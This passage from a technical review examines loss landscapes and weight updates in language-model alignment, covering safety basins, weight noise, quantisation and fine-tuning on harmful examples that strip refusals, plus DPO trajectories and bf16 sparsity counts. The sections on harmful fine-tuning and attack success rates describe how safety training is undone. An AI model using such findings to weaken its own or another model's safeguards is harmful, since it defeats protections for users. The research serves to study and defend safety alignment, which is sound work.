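VISAGE scores differ between models that are almost equally safe at the centre, so they add information. But the formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds. A basin that is perfectly safe up to a = 0.1 would score 100 if all attacks succeeded beyond that point, and so would one that is perfectly safe up to a = 0.4. The score therefore measures depth rather than width, and Peng and colleagues list width as a measure for future work. The score also depends heavily on the system prompt. Without one, Mistral drops below Vicuna, and an earlier Mistral version falls from 74.11 to 20.78.

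Peng and colleagues proposed using VISAGE to predict how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning, and tested this on two models. After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of the 520 requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, they complied with 95.4% and 96.7%. The order of the two models matches their VISAGE scores, but there was a 50% chance of that happening by luck, and both models had lost nearly all their safety.

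### The shape depends on the direction

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to other abilities. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Each ability formed a basin along a random direction. For Qwen, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 until the random change to each weight had a typical size of 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at a size of 0.004, and to zero at 0.006.

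The Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights had no recognisable basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Chen and colleagues added the same amount of noise to every weight without rescaling, so these comparisons need some caution. As in the VGG-9 experiment, some of the difference in width may come from the magnitude of the weights.

Next they used gradient steps to search for the direction in which a change of the same length did the most damage. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted in that direction, so the plot showed a sharp drop around the same model instead of a basin.

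Directions taken from fine-tuning Qwen fell between these extremes. The landscape towards an official further-trained version of the model resembled the one in random directions. The basins were narrower towards a version trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Safety collapsed quickly towards a version trained for 10 steps on harmful AdvBench examples, while the other abilities held up.

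The distances make the contrast clearer. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights adds up to a vector with a norm of 0.003 · √(7 billion), or about 251, and Chen and colleagues take this as the size of Qwen's basin. They also measured how far other versions of the model lie from the chat version:

| Other version of Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from the chat version |
|---|---|
| Official further-trained version | 152 |
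| Pretrained base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca (higher learning rate) | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuned on AdvBench | 0.071 |

Adding random noise of length 251 to the weights lowers the coding score only from 0.88 to 0.80. But the base model, which Chen and colleagues consider unable to hold a conversation, is a tenth of that distance from the trained model. The AdvBench run moved the weights about 1/3,500 of the basin's supposed radius. Peng and colleagues explain harmful fine-tuning as dragging a model out of its safety basin, but a radius measured in random directions can't support that explanation, because a short step in the right direction is enough to change the model's behavior.

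Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the basin. If a model keeps a score of 0.9 under noise of size 0.003, then fine-tuning that moves it by a distance D can't push the noisy model's score below Φ(1.28 − D/0.003), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This bound holds for any direction of movement. But it falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038, so even the AdvBench run moved the model far beyond the range where the bound is useful.

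In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focus on the choice of directions. One of their axes runs from an unaligned version of Llama 2 to the aligned one, and the other follows fine-tuning on harmful data. The model stayed safe over a long distance along the first axis but quickly became unsafe along the second, a pattern they call a narrow safety basin. They conclude that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is what endangers safety, and they penalise it during fine-tuning. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the penalty lowered the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%.

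The penalty may work, but the explanation is too broad. In a space with billions of axes, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, including the random directions along which Peng and colleagues found wide basins. The plot shows that the harmful direction is dangerous, but not that it is dangerous because it is at right angles to the alignment direction.

### How the score shapes the landscape

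The flat floor and steep walls of a basin depend partly on how researchers score the answers. Chen and colleagues scored each answer 1 or 0, for right or wrong, or for safe or unsafe. When they plotted likelihoods instead, the basin disappeared and the curve was smooth. Suppose a model always writes the most probable first word, and the only candidates are a refusal and "Sure". If noise lowers the probability of the refusal from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still refuses, but at 0.49 it writes "Sure". The plotted score stays flat and then jumps, although the probability has fallen steadily.

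Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold doesn't fully explain the basin, because inside it the model often rephrases its answers and still gets them right. This shows that the outputs change within the basin, but a score that accepts any correct wording would hide gradual changes too.

Not every test finds a flat region around the trained model. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) added noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, separately, quantised them (stored them with fewer digits). Both consistently raised the attack success rate, and the strongest quantisation, which used 4 bits for weights and activations, did more damage. Small random changes can also help. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many random changes to a large pretrained model improve it at some particular task, while almost none do in small models. Its method samples many such changes, keeps the best and takes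 a majority vote across the resulting models, and it performs competitively with PPO and GRPO. An average over several tasks could therefore look flat even when performance rises on one task and falls on another.

### Comparing landscapes before and after fine-tuning

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, compared the loss landscape of Llama-3 8B Instruct before and after further fine-tuning, a comparison missing from the plots above. They plotted the loss on harmful and on general texts, using 32 samples and a grid of 20 by 20 models. For each axis, they multiplied the entries of the loss gradient by a new set of random factors.

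To compare two surfaces, Bach and colleagues estimated the curvature at each grid point, correlated the two sets of values, and measured the difference as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation. After LoRA fine-tuning, the landscape for harmful texts differed by 12.79% and the one for general texts by 71.98%. In their other comparison, the figures were 1.46% for harmful texts and 20.37% for general texts. They infer that fine-tuning leaves the model's safety mechanisms largely intact and moves them to less influential regions of parameter space.

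The method leaves room for doubt. The researchers generated the axes separately for each model, so the two surfaces are slices along different planes. Because the measure uses an absolute value, a surface turned upside down would count as identical to the original. Behaviour also changed substantially even though the landscape was preserved. On AdvBench, LoRA fine-tuning raised the harmful response rate of the closely related Llama-3.1 8B from 1.4% to 25.5%. The loss on a harmful text measures the probability the model assigns to that text, not whether the model would refuse a request.

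The repair method that Bach and colleagues built on this idea outperformed competing methods in their tests. It reduced the harmful response rate to 3.0%, and on Qwen 2.5 7B its VISAGE score was 56.1, compared with 21.1 after plain LoRA fine-tuning. These results support the method but don't establish that the landscape explains its success. The experiment also used ordinary instruction data, so it can't show what preference training does to a landscape.

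### Landscapes without weights

Some figures titled "DPO loss landscape" have no weights on their axes at all. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* by Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) contains a clear example. They write x₁ for the preferred answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ for the same ratio for the rejected answer. The DPO loss for one pair of answers then becomes

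```
L  =  −log( x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) )
```

Feng and colleagues plot this formula as a surface over x₁ and x₂, with both reference probabilities set to 1, and add arrows for the direction of steepest descent. The slope along x₂ is x₁/x₂ times as steep as the slope along x₁, so it is four times as steep when the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. They conclude from this that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

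The surface comes from the formula alone, so it is the same for every model and training run with the same β. It helps explain the loss function, but its points don't correspond to particular sets of weights, so it doesn't show movement through parameter space. A real model also can't adjust the two probabilities separately, because each training step changes weights that affect both. The arrows on Feng and colleagues' surface always point towards a higher probability for the preferred answer, but in real DPO runs that probability can fall, which Ren and Sutherland explain with the squeezing effect.

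### Bowls, saddles and the path of training

When a slice through the weights shows a ridge or a second valley, the feature is real. A convex function is bowl-shaped, with no humps or separate valleys, and every straight slice through it is also convex. So a slice that isn't convex proves that the full landscape isn't either.

A random slice can curve upwards even when some directions lower the loss. In a landscape with 1,000 axes, for example, the loss might curve upwards along 600 and equally strongly downwards along the other 400. The centre is then a saddle, and moving along any of those 400 axes would lower the loss. A random direction mixes all 1,000 axes, so its curvature is on average proportional to 600 − 400 = 200, with a standard deviation of about 45. Almost every random slice therefore curves upwards, and the centre looks like a minimum.

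Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, prove that the average curvature in a random slice is the sum of the curvatures along all the axes of the full landscape. In a worked example from *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), only about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices through a known saddle looked like a saddle. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend slicing along the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature instead. They tested this on image classifiers with up to about 7 million weights.

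Li and colleagues knew of the problem and checked their plots by computing the strongest curvatures directly. For their image classifiers, downward curvature was negligible in the regions that looked convex. Chen and colleagues accept that some directions around a language model must improve it, since further fine-tuning does. Random slices miss these directions because they are extremely rare.

A slice along a trained direction can reveal differences in the landscape around two models that their scores don't show. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) moved a base model's weights along the update that GRPO had produced. Accuracy climbed to the trained model's level within a very short distance and dropped soon after. The paper did the same for evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. This update reached similar accuracy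 but was much longer, and its effect on other tasks resembled that of a random direction.

Even a slice like this shows only the straight line between two checkpoints, and the training run may have curved far from it. A plot on random axes would show almost none of the run. According to a formula that Li and colleagues cite, the typical cosine between two random directions in a space with n axes is about √(2/(πn)). For 8 billion weights that is roughly 0.000009, so an update with a norm of 1 would typically move only that far along a random axis.

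## Why the movement of weights is seldom drawn

Researchers have been drawing the movement of weights since 1989, and by 2024 they had done so for language models with up to 12 billion weights. So when Galatolo and colleagues wrote in March 2025, "No works explore how the weights move in the parameter space," their claim was wrong if taken literally. But the earlier studies covered small networks, image classifiers, text classifiers and pretraining, not preference optimisation.

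### Two wrong citations

Galatolo and colleagues contrast weights with the things researchers usually visualise and cite an example of each, but two of the examples don't fit. They cite *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) for plots of the loss landscape, but that paper is about single weights that a model can't do without, and how to preserve them when compressing the model. They cite *LLM Inference Unveiled* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2024) for t-SNE maps of hidden states, but it surveys ways to run language models efficiently. Its main tool is the roofline plot, which shows whether a chip's processor or its memory limits the speed of a computation. Their citation for attention maps, Vig's paper on BertViz, is correct.

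Landscape plots and t-SNE maps of language models are common, so the contrast holds without these citations. The claim that nobody had studied how weights move is harder to accept on trust because it depends on a thorough literature search, and two wrong citations in the preceding paragraph reduce confidence in that search.

### Training paths since 1989

In *Neural Network Visualization* (1989), Wejchert and Tesauro of IBM drew "trajectory diagrams" of tiny networks. They gave each weight a spoke at its own angle, drew an arrow along each spoke with a length proportional to the weight's size, and added the arrows to get one point. They acknowledged that the method loses information. For example, with three spokes 120 degrees apart, the weights (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) both land in the centre.

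The diagrams were still useful. One network, with six inputs and two hidden units, had to recognise symmetric patterns. When training succeeded, the paths of the two hidden units either matched or mirrored each other. When it failed, one of them usually took a completely different path early on. But on the researchers' workstation, the animation ran at a comfortable speed only for networks with up to about 30 weights.

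*Visualization of learning in multilayer perceptron networks using principal component analysis* (Gallagher and Downs, 2003) replaced the spokes with PCA. *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA* (Lorch, 2016) applied the same idea to small image classifiers. One classifier had 145,578 weights, which Lorch saved every 5 steps for 5,000 steps. PCA on the 1,000 snapshots took a minute or two. Lorch, too, called such pictures rare, and said this was because movement in so many dimensions is hard to make intelligible. Li and colleagues later drew PCA paths for VGG-9, with one point per pass through the data.

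The step to language models came in 2019. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-large, a text model with 345 million weights, on four classification datasets. They plotted one point per pass through the data, using two coordinates:

```
along  =  (δ_i · δ) / ‖δ‖²
aside  =  √( ‖δ_i‖² / ‖δ‖²  −  along² )
```

Here δ is the whole update from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights, and δ_i is the update after i passes. If δ = (1, 0, 0) and δ_i = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), the weights have moved half the way toward their end point and are 0.5 away from the straight line between start and end. BERT's weights moved more directly toward their end point than those of the same network trained from scratch.

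The loss surface behind the points in these plots is less trustworthy. Hao and colleagues used the update from fine-tuning on another dataset as its vertical axis. But "aside" measures a detour in any direction, and the plot draws every detour along that axis, so the loss shown beneath a point may not be that checkpoint's loss. The finding about directness still holds, because it depends only on the two coordinates.

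*Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest counterexample to the claim, which was made a year later. It studies the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, at eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Its "trajectory map" is a grid with a row and a column for each checkpoint, where each cell gives the cosine between two checkpoints' weight vectors. Across four models of increasing size, the average cosine rose from 0.650 to 0.815, so the weights of larger models changed direction less during training. A version for that year's ICML conference adds "and LLMs" to the title.

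Such a map would show little of a preference run, which starts from trained weights and usually changes them only slightly. Even the toy matrix from the first section, whose update was 8% of its length, has a cosine of 0.997 with its updated version. Seeing the change requires subtracting the starting weights first. Singh and colleagues define a relative map that does this, but they didn't apply it to preference training. Neither they nor Hao and colleagues had a reward model whose path they could compare with the policy's, whereas Galatolo and colleagues drew both paths.

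### Storage

At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, and 100 checkpoints take up 1.6 TB. Saving a reward model of the same size alongside the policy doubles that to 3.2 TB. A checkpoint from which training can resume also includes the two running averages that AdamW keeps for every weight. At four bytes for each of the three numbers, it takes up 96 GB. Developers who save checkpoints mainly in case of a crash therefore have a good reason to delete the old ones.

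Drawing the path requires only the weights, however, and 1.6 TB fits on one ordinary hard drive. Singh and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Processing all the Pythia checkpoints would have needed several terabytes of cache, so they used every fourth one, or 39 per model. For the 12-billion-weight model, those 39 checkpoints still take up about 0.9 TB at two bytes per weight.

Galatolo and colleagues used LoRA to save storage and computing, but storage alone doesn't seem to have forced that choice. Their model had only about 1 billion weights, so 100 full checkpoints of the policy would have taken up roughly 200 GB. Researchers can also record full fine-tuning in less space by saving only a few matrices. One matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes up 34 MB, so 100 copies take up 3.4 GB.

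Saving fewer checkpoints also reduces storage. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes DPO runs on Llama 3.1 8B that lasted 60 steps, with a checkpoint every 6 steps and a limit of 10 per run. The SFT runs lasted between 100 and 600 steps, and the interval was always a tenth of the run. Ten full checkpoints of this model would take 160 GB. They can show whether a path bends, but not what happens within a few steps.

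The analysis also takes memory. *GradVis* (2019), a paper on a tool for drawing loss surfaces, warns that PCA is hard to apply to larger networks because the resources it needs grow with the cube of both the number of samples and the number of dimensions. That is true of a naive calculation, but one can compute the exact distances between checkpoints piece by piece, without holding all the checkpoints in memory.

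### Checkpoints from inside the preference stage

Someone who doesn't want to train a model needs checkpoints that others have published, and endpoints are easy to find. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the models its authors downloaded in September and October 2026, including separate SFT and DPO checkpoints for OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion weights. *Coopshift* (2026) uses a base, an SFT and an aligned checkpoint from each of seven model families, among them InternLM2, whose developers used online reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than DPO.

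The weights before and after training are enough to measure the length and direction of an update, provided that one subtracts the checkpoint that training started from. InternLM2's developers, for example, trained the SFT model from InternLM2-Base, but they also released a plain InternLM2, which had gone through additional pretraining. Subtracting the plain version from the SFT model would mix that extra pretraining into the measured update.

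To draw the path, one needs checkpoints from inside the preference stage, and as of late 2026 few releases offer them. The best candidate comes from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo and Tülu models. In the paper *Olmo 3* (2025), its researchers promise access to "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency". The model cards, the descriptions that accompany the downloads, are less clear:

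| Model | Last training stage | What its documentation offers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct DPO | DPO | Intermediate checkpoints, with step_1375 as the example |
| Olmo 3 32B Think DPO | DPO | The endpoint, and a command that lists any other versions |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | RLVR | Intermediate checkpoints, with step_1375 as the example |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | RLVR | Intermediate checkpoints, with step_300 as the example |

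Ai2 states on the Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct DPO card that it has released checkpoints, and shows how to load one from step 1,375. But it gives the same step number for Olmo 3 7B Think, a much smaller model from a different kind of training, so at least one of the two examples may be leftover template text. The Olmo 3 32B Think DPO card has no such example, and the Olmo 3 7B Instruct card has a different step number, but for RLVR. It is safer to run the listing command before planning a study around these checkpoints. Each checkpoint of a 32-billion-weight model also takes up 64 GB.

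Other releases cover the wrong stage of training. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints*, for instance, offers 20 checkpoints from a re-run of Ai2's SFT stage, spaced closely at first and further apart later. That spacing would suit preference training too, if most of the movement happens early.

Researchers save checkpoints during DPO but don't always publish them. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, used checkpoints to find good training settings without finishing every run, and released the configurations and evaluation results. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the whole post-training of OLMo 2 1B, including its DPO stage. They have promised to release "the checkpoints", which may or may not include any saved during DPO.

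If they do, the collection will be unusually valuable. Banaei and colleagues post-trained two versions of the model with the same data, order and random seeds. The versions differed only because the researchers had replaced 0.135% of the tokens in an earlier training stage. Comparing the two DPO paths would show how far apart two nearly identical runs drift, and any claim that two preference methods take different paths needs that baseline.

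For now, the reliable way to get the path of a model's weights is to train the model oneself. A DPO run can be as short as 60 steps, so lack of access mainly hinders people who want to study the large runs behind widely used models.

### Different weights, same model

Rescaling also distorts distances in parameter space. In the small network from the previous section, v · max(0, u·x), going from (u, v) = (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) changes no output but moves the point by √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. Raising u from 1 to 1.1 and leaving v at 1 moves the point by only 0.1 but increases every positive output by 10%. A picture of the weights would place two models with identical outputs about 11 times as far apart as two models with different outputs.

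LoRA has a similar freedom. It stores an update as the product BA, and for any invertible matrix M with r rows and columns,

```
(BM)(M⁻¹A)  =  B(MM⁻¹)A  =  BA
```

With r = 1, M is a single number. For the rank-one update from the first section, three choices give:

| M | BM (a column) | M⁻¹A (a row) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.15, −0.15) | (1, 1) | rows (0.15, 0.15) and (−0.15, −0.15) |
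| 10 | (1.5, −1.5) | (0.1, 0.1) | the same |
| −1 | (−0.15, 0.15) | (−1, −1) | the same |

The runs with M = 1 and M = −1 made the same change to the model, but the cosine between their stored numbers is −1, as if they had moved in opposite directions. With r = 8, M has 64 entries that can vary in this way for each matrix that LoRA adapts. Multiplying B and A before making any comparison avoids this problem.

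Another way to avoid the problem is to compare networks by their predictions instead of their weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compares training paths this way, matching stages at which two runs have made equal progress. Networks that make the same predictions occupy the same point even if their weights differ, but the resulting picture can't show which weights moved.

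This obstacle is much smaller when all the checkpoints come from one run. The most troublesome symmetry is the reordering of hidden units, which can make two independently trained networks look unrelated. In the previous section's example, swapping two hidden units changes each unit's weights by twice their length. A fine-tuning run that takes small steps from one starting point is very unlikely to make such a swap, so row 500 of a matrix still belongs to the same hidden unit at the end. The same is true of several runs that start from one SFT checkpoint.

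Rescaling doesn't vanish as completely. At (2, 0.5), the direction that leaves the outputs unchanged is (2, −0.5), and the gradient is proportional to (0.5, 2), which is at right angles to it (2·0.5 − 0.5·2 = 0). A small step of plain gradient descent therefore causes almost no rescaling. But AdamW's first steps are about the same size for every weight, so here it moves along (1, 1). The component of that step along (2, −0.5) is about half the step's length. Part of a real update's norm may therefore come from movement that has no effect on the model, even within a single run.

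### What a single weight means

Suppose training raises u from 1 to 1.1 in the same small network. For the input 1, the output rises by 0.1 if v = 1, rises by 0.001 if v = 0.01, and falls by 0.1 if v = −1. The change in u alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened. In a transformer, the effect of changing one entry depends on the input it receives from earlier layers and on how dozens of later matrices transform the result. The entries of ΔW mean nothing to a person before analysis, unlike the pixels in a photograph or the words in a prompt.

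The super weights Yu and colleagues discovered look like an exception. Removing a single weight can raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. In Llama-7B, this weight is in an early MLP. According to Apple, whose researchers worked on the study, removing thousands of other unusually large weights does little damage, even though some are larger than the super weight. A heat map of the matrix that coloured entries by size wouldn't have singled it out.

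The researchers found the super weight through activations instead. They ran the model once and looked for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the MLP's last matrix, which together identify one entry. They also used activations to learn what the weight does. It produces a very large activation that persists through the later layers and makes stopwords (very common words such as "the") less likely. When the weight is removed, the probability of stopwords rises sharply.

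*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested whether a model could be fine-tuned through such weights alone, and found that it could not. The experiments trained between 100 and 8,192 of them and froze everything else. Another experiment also trained the eight entries around each one, as local context. But neighbouring entries in a weight matrix have no special connection, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. A reordered copy of the model would have different neighbours and behave the same way. The relevant context is the weights that a number passes through before and after the trained weight, and most of those are in other matrices.

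A heat map of ΔW can mislead readers who assume that neighboring cells are related, because the order of the units is arbitrary. A bright patch may appear only because of that order. A bright row or column is more informative because it stays a row or column when the units are reordered, and it shows that training changed many of one unit's incoming or outgoing weights.

A shared starting point makes the subtraction legitimate, but the resulting numbers still have no labels. Researchers can learn more from larger groups of weights. Singh and colleagues drew a separate map for each layer of the 160-million-weight Pythia model and found that the query, key and value matrices in the middle layers were the last to settle on a direction. In models with more than about a billion weights, this difference between layers largely disappeared. The pattern helps describe how training proceeds, but it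 doesn't yet show what those matrices learned.

### Quicker results elsewhere

Experiments on activations have also been quicker. Galeone and colleagues could add a direction to Gemma's hidden states and see at once whether the code fences disappeared, without training anything. Studying a weight update requires a training run. One round of RLOO on conversation data took Galatolo and colleagues five hours on four A100 GPUs for a model with 1 billion weights.

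For a long time it was also unclear whether the effort was worthwhile. In 2016, Lorch doubted that drawing training paths would improve training. In 2018, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that PCA turns even a long random walk into smooth, regular curves. This made it harder to argue that a smooth path reveals something about learning.

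Practical results have followed. Singh and colleagues noticed that the weights of an image classifier barely changed direction after the first quarter of training. They stopped training nearly all of them at that point and continued with only 1,376 scaling and offset numbers, about 0.5% of the total. Accuracy was within two percentage points of full training, whereas training only those numbers from the start gave 54.8% instead of 91.2%. They didn't try this on language models because of the cost. Galatolo and colleagues used patterns in their recorded updates to design a training method that needs less memory.

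The doubtful payoff seems to matter more than storage or access, because researchers who already have checkpoints use them for other purposes. Mahadik had checkpoints saved during many DPO runs and used them to predict which settings would score best. Banaei and colleagues used theirs to test how well a model remembers particular documents. Both questions can be answered by running the model, without a picture of how its weights moved.

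## Measuring how much changed, and where

The simplest way to compare the checkpoints from before and after preference training is to compute the relative norm of the update, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, for each matrix. The next simplest is to compute the share of weights that changed at all, and the third is to draw a map with one cell per weight and mark the ones that changed.

None of these can stand in for another. Here are three updates to the toy matrix from the first section:

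| Rows of the update | Relative norm | Share of weights changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.2) | 8% | 100% | 2 |
| (0.158, 0.158) and (−0.158, −0.158) | 8% | 100% | 1 |
| (0.224, 0) and (0, 0.224) | 8% | 50% | 2 |

The last update has full rank but leaves half of the weights unchanged, so its **update sparsity** is 50%. The term describes only the update, and the trained model still has all its weights.

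### Small subnetworks

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after training with seven algorithms, including DPO, PPO and GRPO. By their count, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. In the DPO stage of Tülu 3, the figure was 81.4% for the 8-billion-weight model and 95.2% for the 70-billion-weight one. SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

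The changed weights were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of them. Only the layer normalisation weights (small sets of scaling factors between the big matrices) hardly changed. In the four models tested, the updates had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the highest possible rank, but a few scattered zeros can produce a rank that high. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01) has rank one, and replacing the 0.01 with zero raises the rank to two. An update with a simple underlying structure could therefore still have full rank in the saved file.

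Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights, which they call a subnetwork, would have been enough. They trained a model normally and listed the weights that ended up different. Then they repeated the training from the same starting weights, with the same data and settings, but set the gradients of all the remaining weights to zero. For DPO, the second model matched the first in 94.0% of its weights and scored 41.9 on average across five tests, compared with 40.3 for full training. For PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps, 90.5% of the weights matched, and the second model scored 72.2 in mathematics, compared with 69.8 for full training.

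The 94% match is less striking than it seems because the frozen weights agree automatically. Full training had left them unchanged too. If the full run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as in the published Tülu 3 model, only about two thirds of the trained weights agree. Mukherjee and colleagues add that all the weights agree to within 0.0001, but interpreting this requires knowing how many of the starting model's weights were already that close to the fully trained ones. The scores are better evidence that the frozen weights did not need training. Even so, finding the subnetwork requires a complete training run.

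### What a bf16 number can hold

These counts depend on how a computer stores a weight. Most current models use bfloat16, or bf16, a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. For a weight between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the spacing is therefore 2^(e−7), and it grows with the weight. Two examples show what this does to a measurement:

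```
A weight near 0.02
  2^−6 = 0.0156  ≤  0.02  <  2^−5 = 0.0313       spacing 2^−13 = 0.000122
  neighbouring values:   0.0198975   0.0200195   0.0201416
  0.0200195 + 0.0000010 = 0.0200205   →   rounds back to 0.0200195

A weight near 0.001
  2^−10 = 0.00098  ≤  0.001  <  2^−9 = 0.00195   spacing 2^−17 = 0.0000076
  neighbouring values:   0.0009995   0.0010071
  the difference, 0.0000076, is below a tolerance of 0.00001
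```

In the first example, the training step is 0.000001, which is typical in reinforcement learning. The stored weight doesn't change, because the step would have to exceed 0.000061, half the spacing, to reach the next value. In the second, the stored weight changes by one full spacing. But Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so they would have counted this weight as unchanged.

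Above about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are at least 0.000015 apart, and the tolerance does no harm. Below that it hides real changes. The appendix of their paper shows how many, by repeating the count with a tolerance of 0.00000001:

| Model and method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
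| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B (base, after SFT), SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-ORPO-alpha | 53.2% | 50.4% |

KTO, SimPO and ORPO are preference methods related to DPO. Eurus KTO, which has the highest sparsity in the main results, drops by 24 points. All the drops of more than 20 points are in models derived from Mistral 7B, as one would expect if Mistral's weights are smaller than Llama's. The sparsity in the last row was already below the paper's stated minimum of 68.5%. The main results also contain a slip. They list one SimPO model's sparsity as 86.5%, but the appendix gives 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for a different SimPO model.

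The gap between these methods and SFT survives the correction, though the headline range doesn't.

The same spacing may explain why the layer normalisation weights hardly moved. They start pretraining at 1 and usually remain much larger than the entries of a weight matrix. Between 1 and 2, bf16 values are 0.0078 apart. At the learning rate of Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO run, 0.0000005, a weight in that range would need thousands of steps in one direction to get halfway to the next value.

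### An exact count

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

```
| w_after − w_before |  ≤  0.001 · max( |w_before|, |w_after| )
```

Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so only identical stored values pass the test. In the example near 0.001, the change is 0.76% of the weight, so the test detects it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a fixed tolerance can make the opposite error and report a change that bf16 doesn't store. Their example compares 1024.001 with 1024.002, but a bf16 file can't contain either number. For stored checkpoints, the only error a fixed tolerance can make is to miss a change.

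They used this test on models trained by RLVR, mostly on mathematics and code, and found that 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT.

| Starting model | Training | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 68.3% |
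| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, mixed data | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, mathematics | 91.7% |

The run on mixed data comes from a project on prolonged training. Longer training generally changes more weights. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), sparsity fell gradually during PPO training in models with 1 and 4 billion weights. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same in 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run, where the decline levelled off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps, but that count used the looser tolerance.

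### Maps of the changed entries

Zhu and colleagues also asked where the changes land. They took five models that different groups had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and marked each weight with a 1 if it had changed and a 0 if not. The average of the five marks is the consensus ratio. With three runs and a small matrix it looks like this:

```
  run 1        run 2        run 3           consensus
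 1 1 0 1      1 1 1 1      1 0 1 1      1.00  0.67  0.67  1.00
 0 0 0 1      0 0 0 0      0 1 0 0      0.00  0.33  0.00  0.33
 1 1 1 0      1 0 1 1      1 1 1 1      1.00  0.67  1.00  0.67
```

The first and third rows stand out as stripes. The real maps, drawn for layer 13, had horizontal stripes in the query, key and value matrices and vertical ones in W_o. Reordering the hidden units would not remove these stripes. The horizontal stripes in W_v are consistent with the vertical ones in W_o, because a row of W_v produces one number inside an attention head and a column of W_o receives one.

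In their own training run, the same rows stood out at steps 240, 720 and 1,200, while the total number of changed weights grew. Models from the Llama and Mistral families also had stripes.

Measurements support the impression that separate runs change many of the same weights. For two runs, Zhu and colleagues divided the number of weights that both changed by the number that at least one changed. This ratio averaged 0.58 in the query matrix of layer 13, against 0.43 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues instead measured the share of one run's changed weights that another run also changed. For two DPO runs with different random seeds, the share was 60.5%, against 36.7% expected by chance. For a DPO run and a PRIME run on different data, it was 59.1% in one direction and 33.2% in the other, against 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

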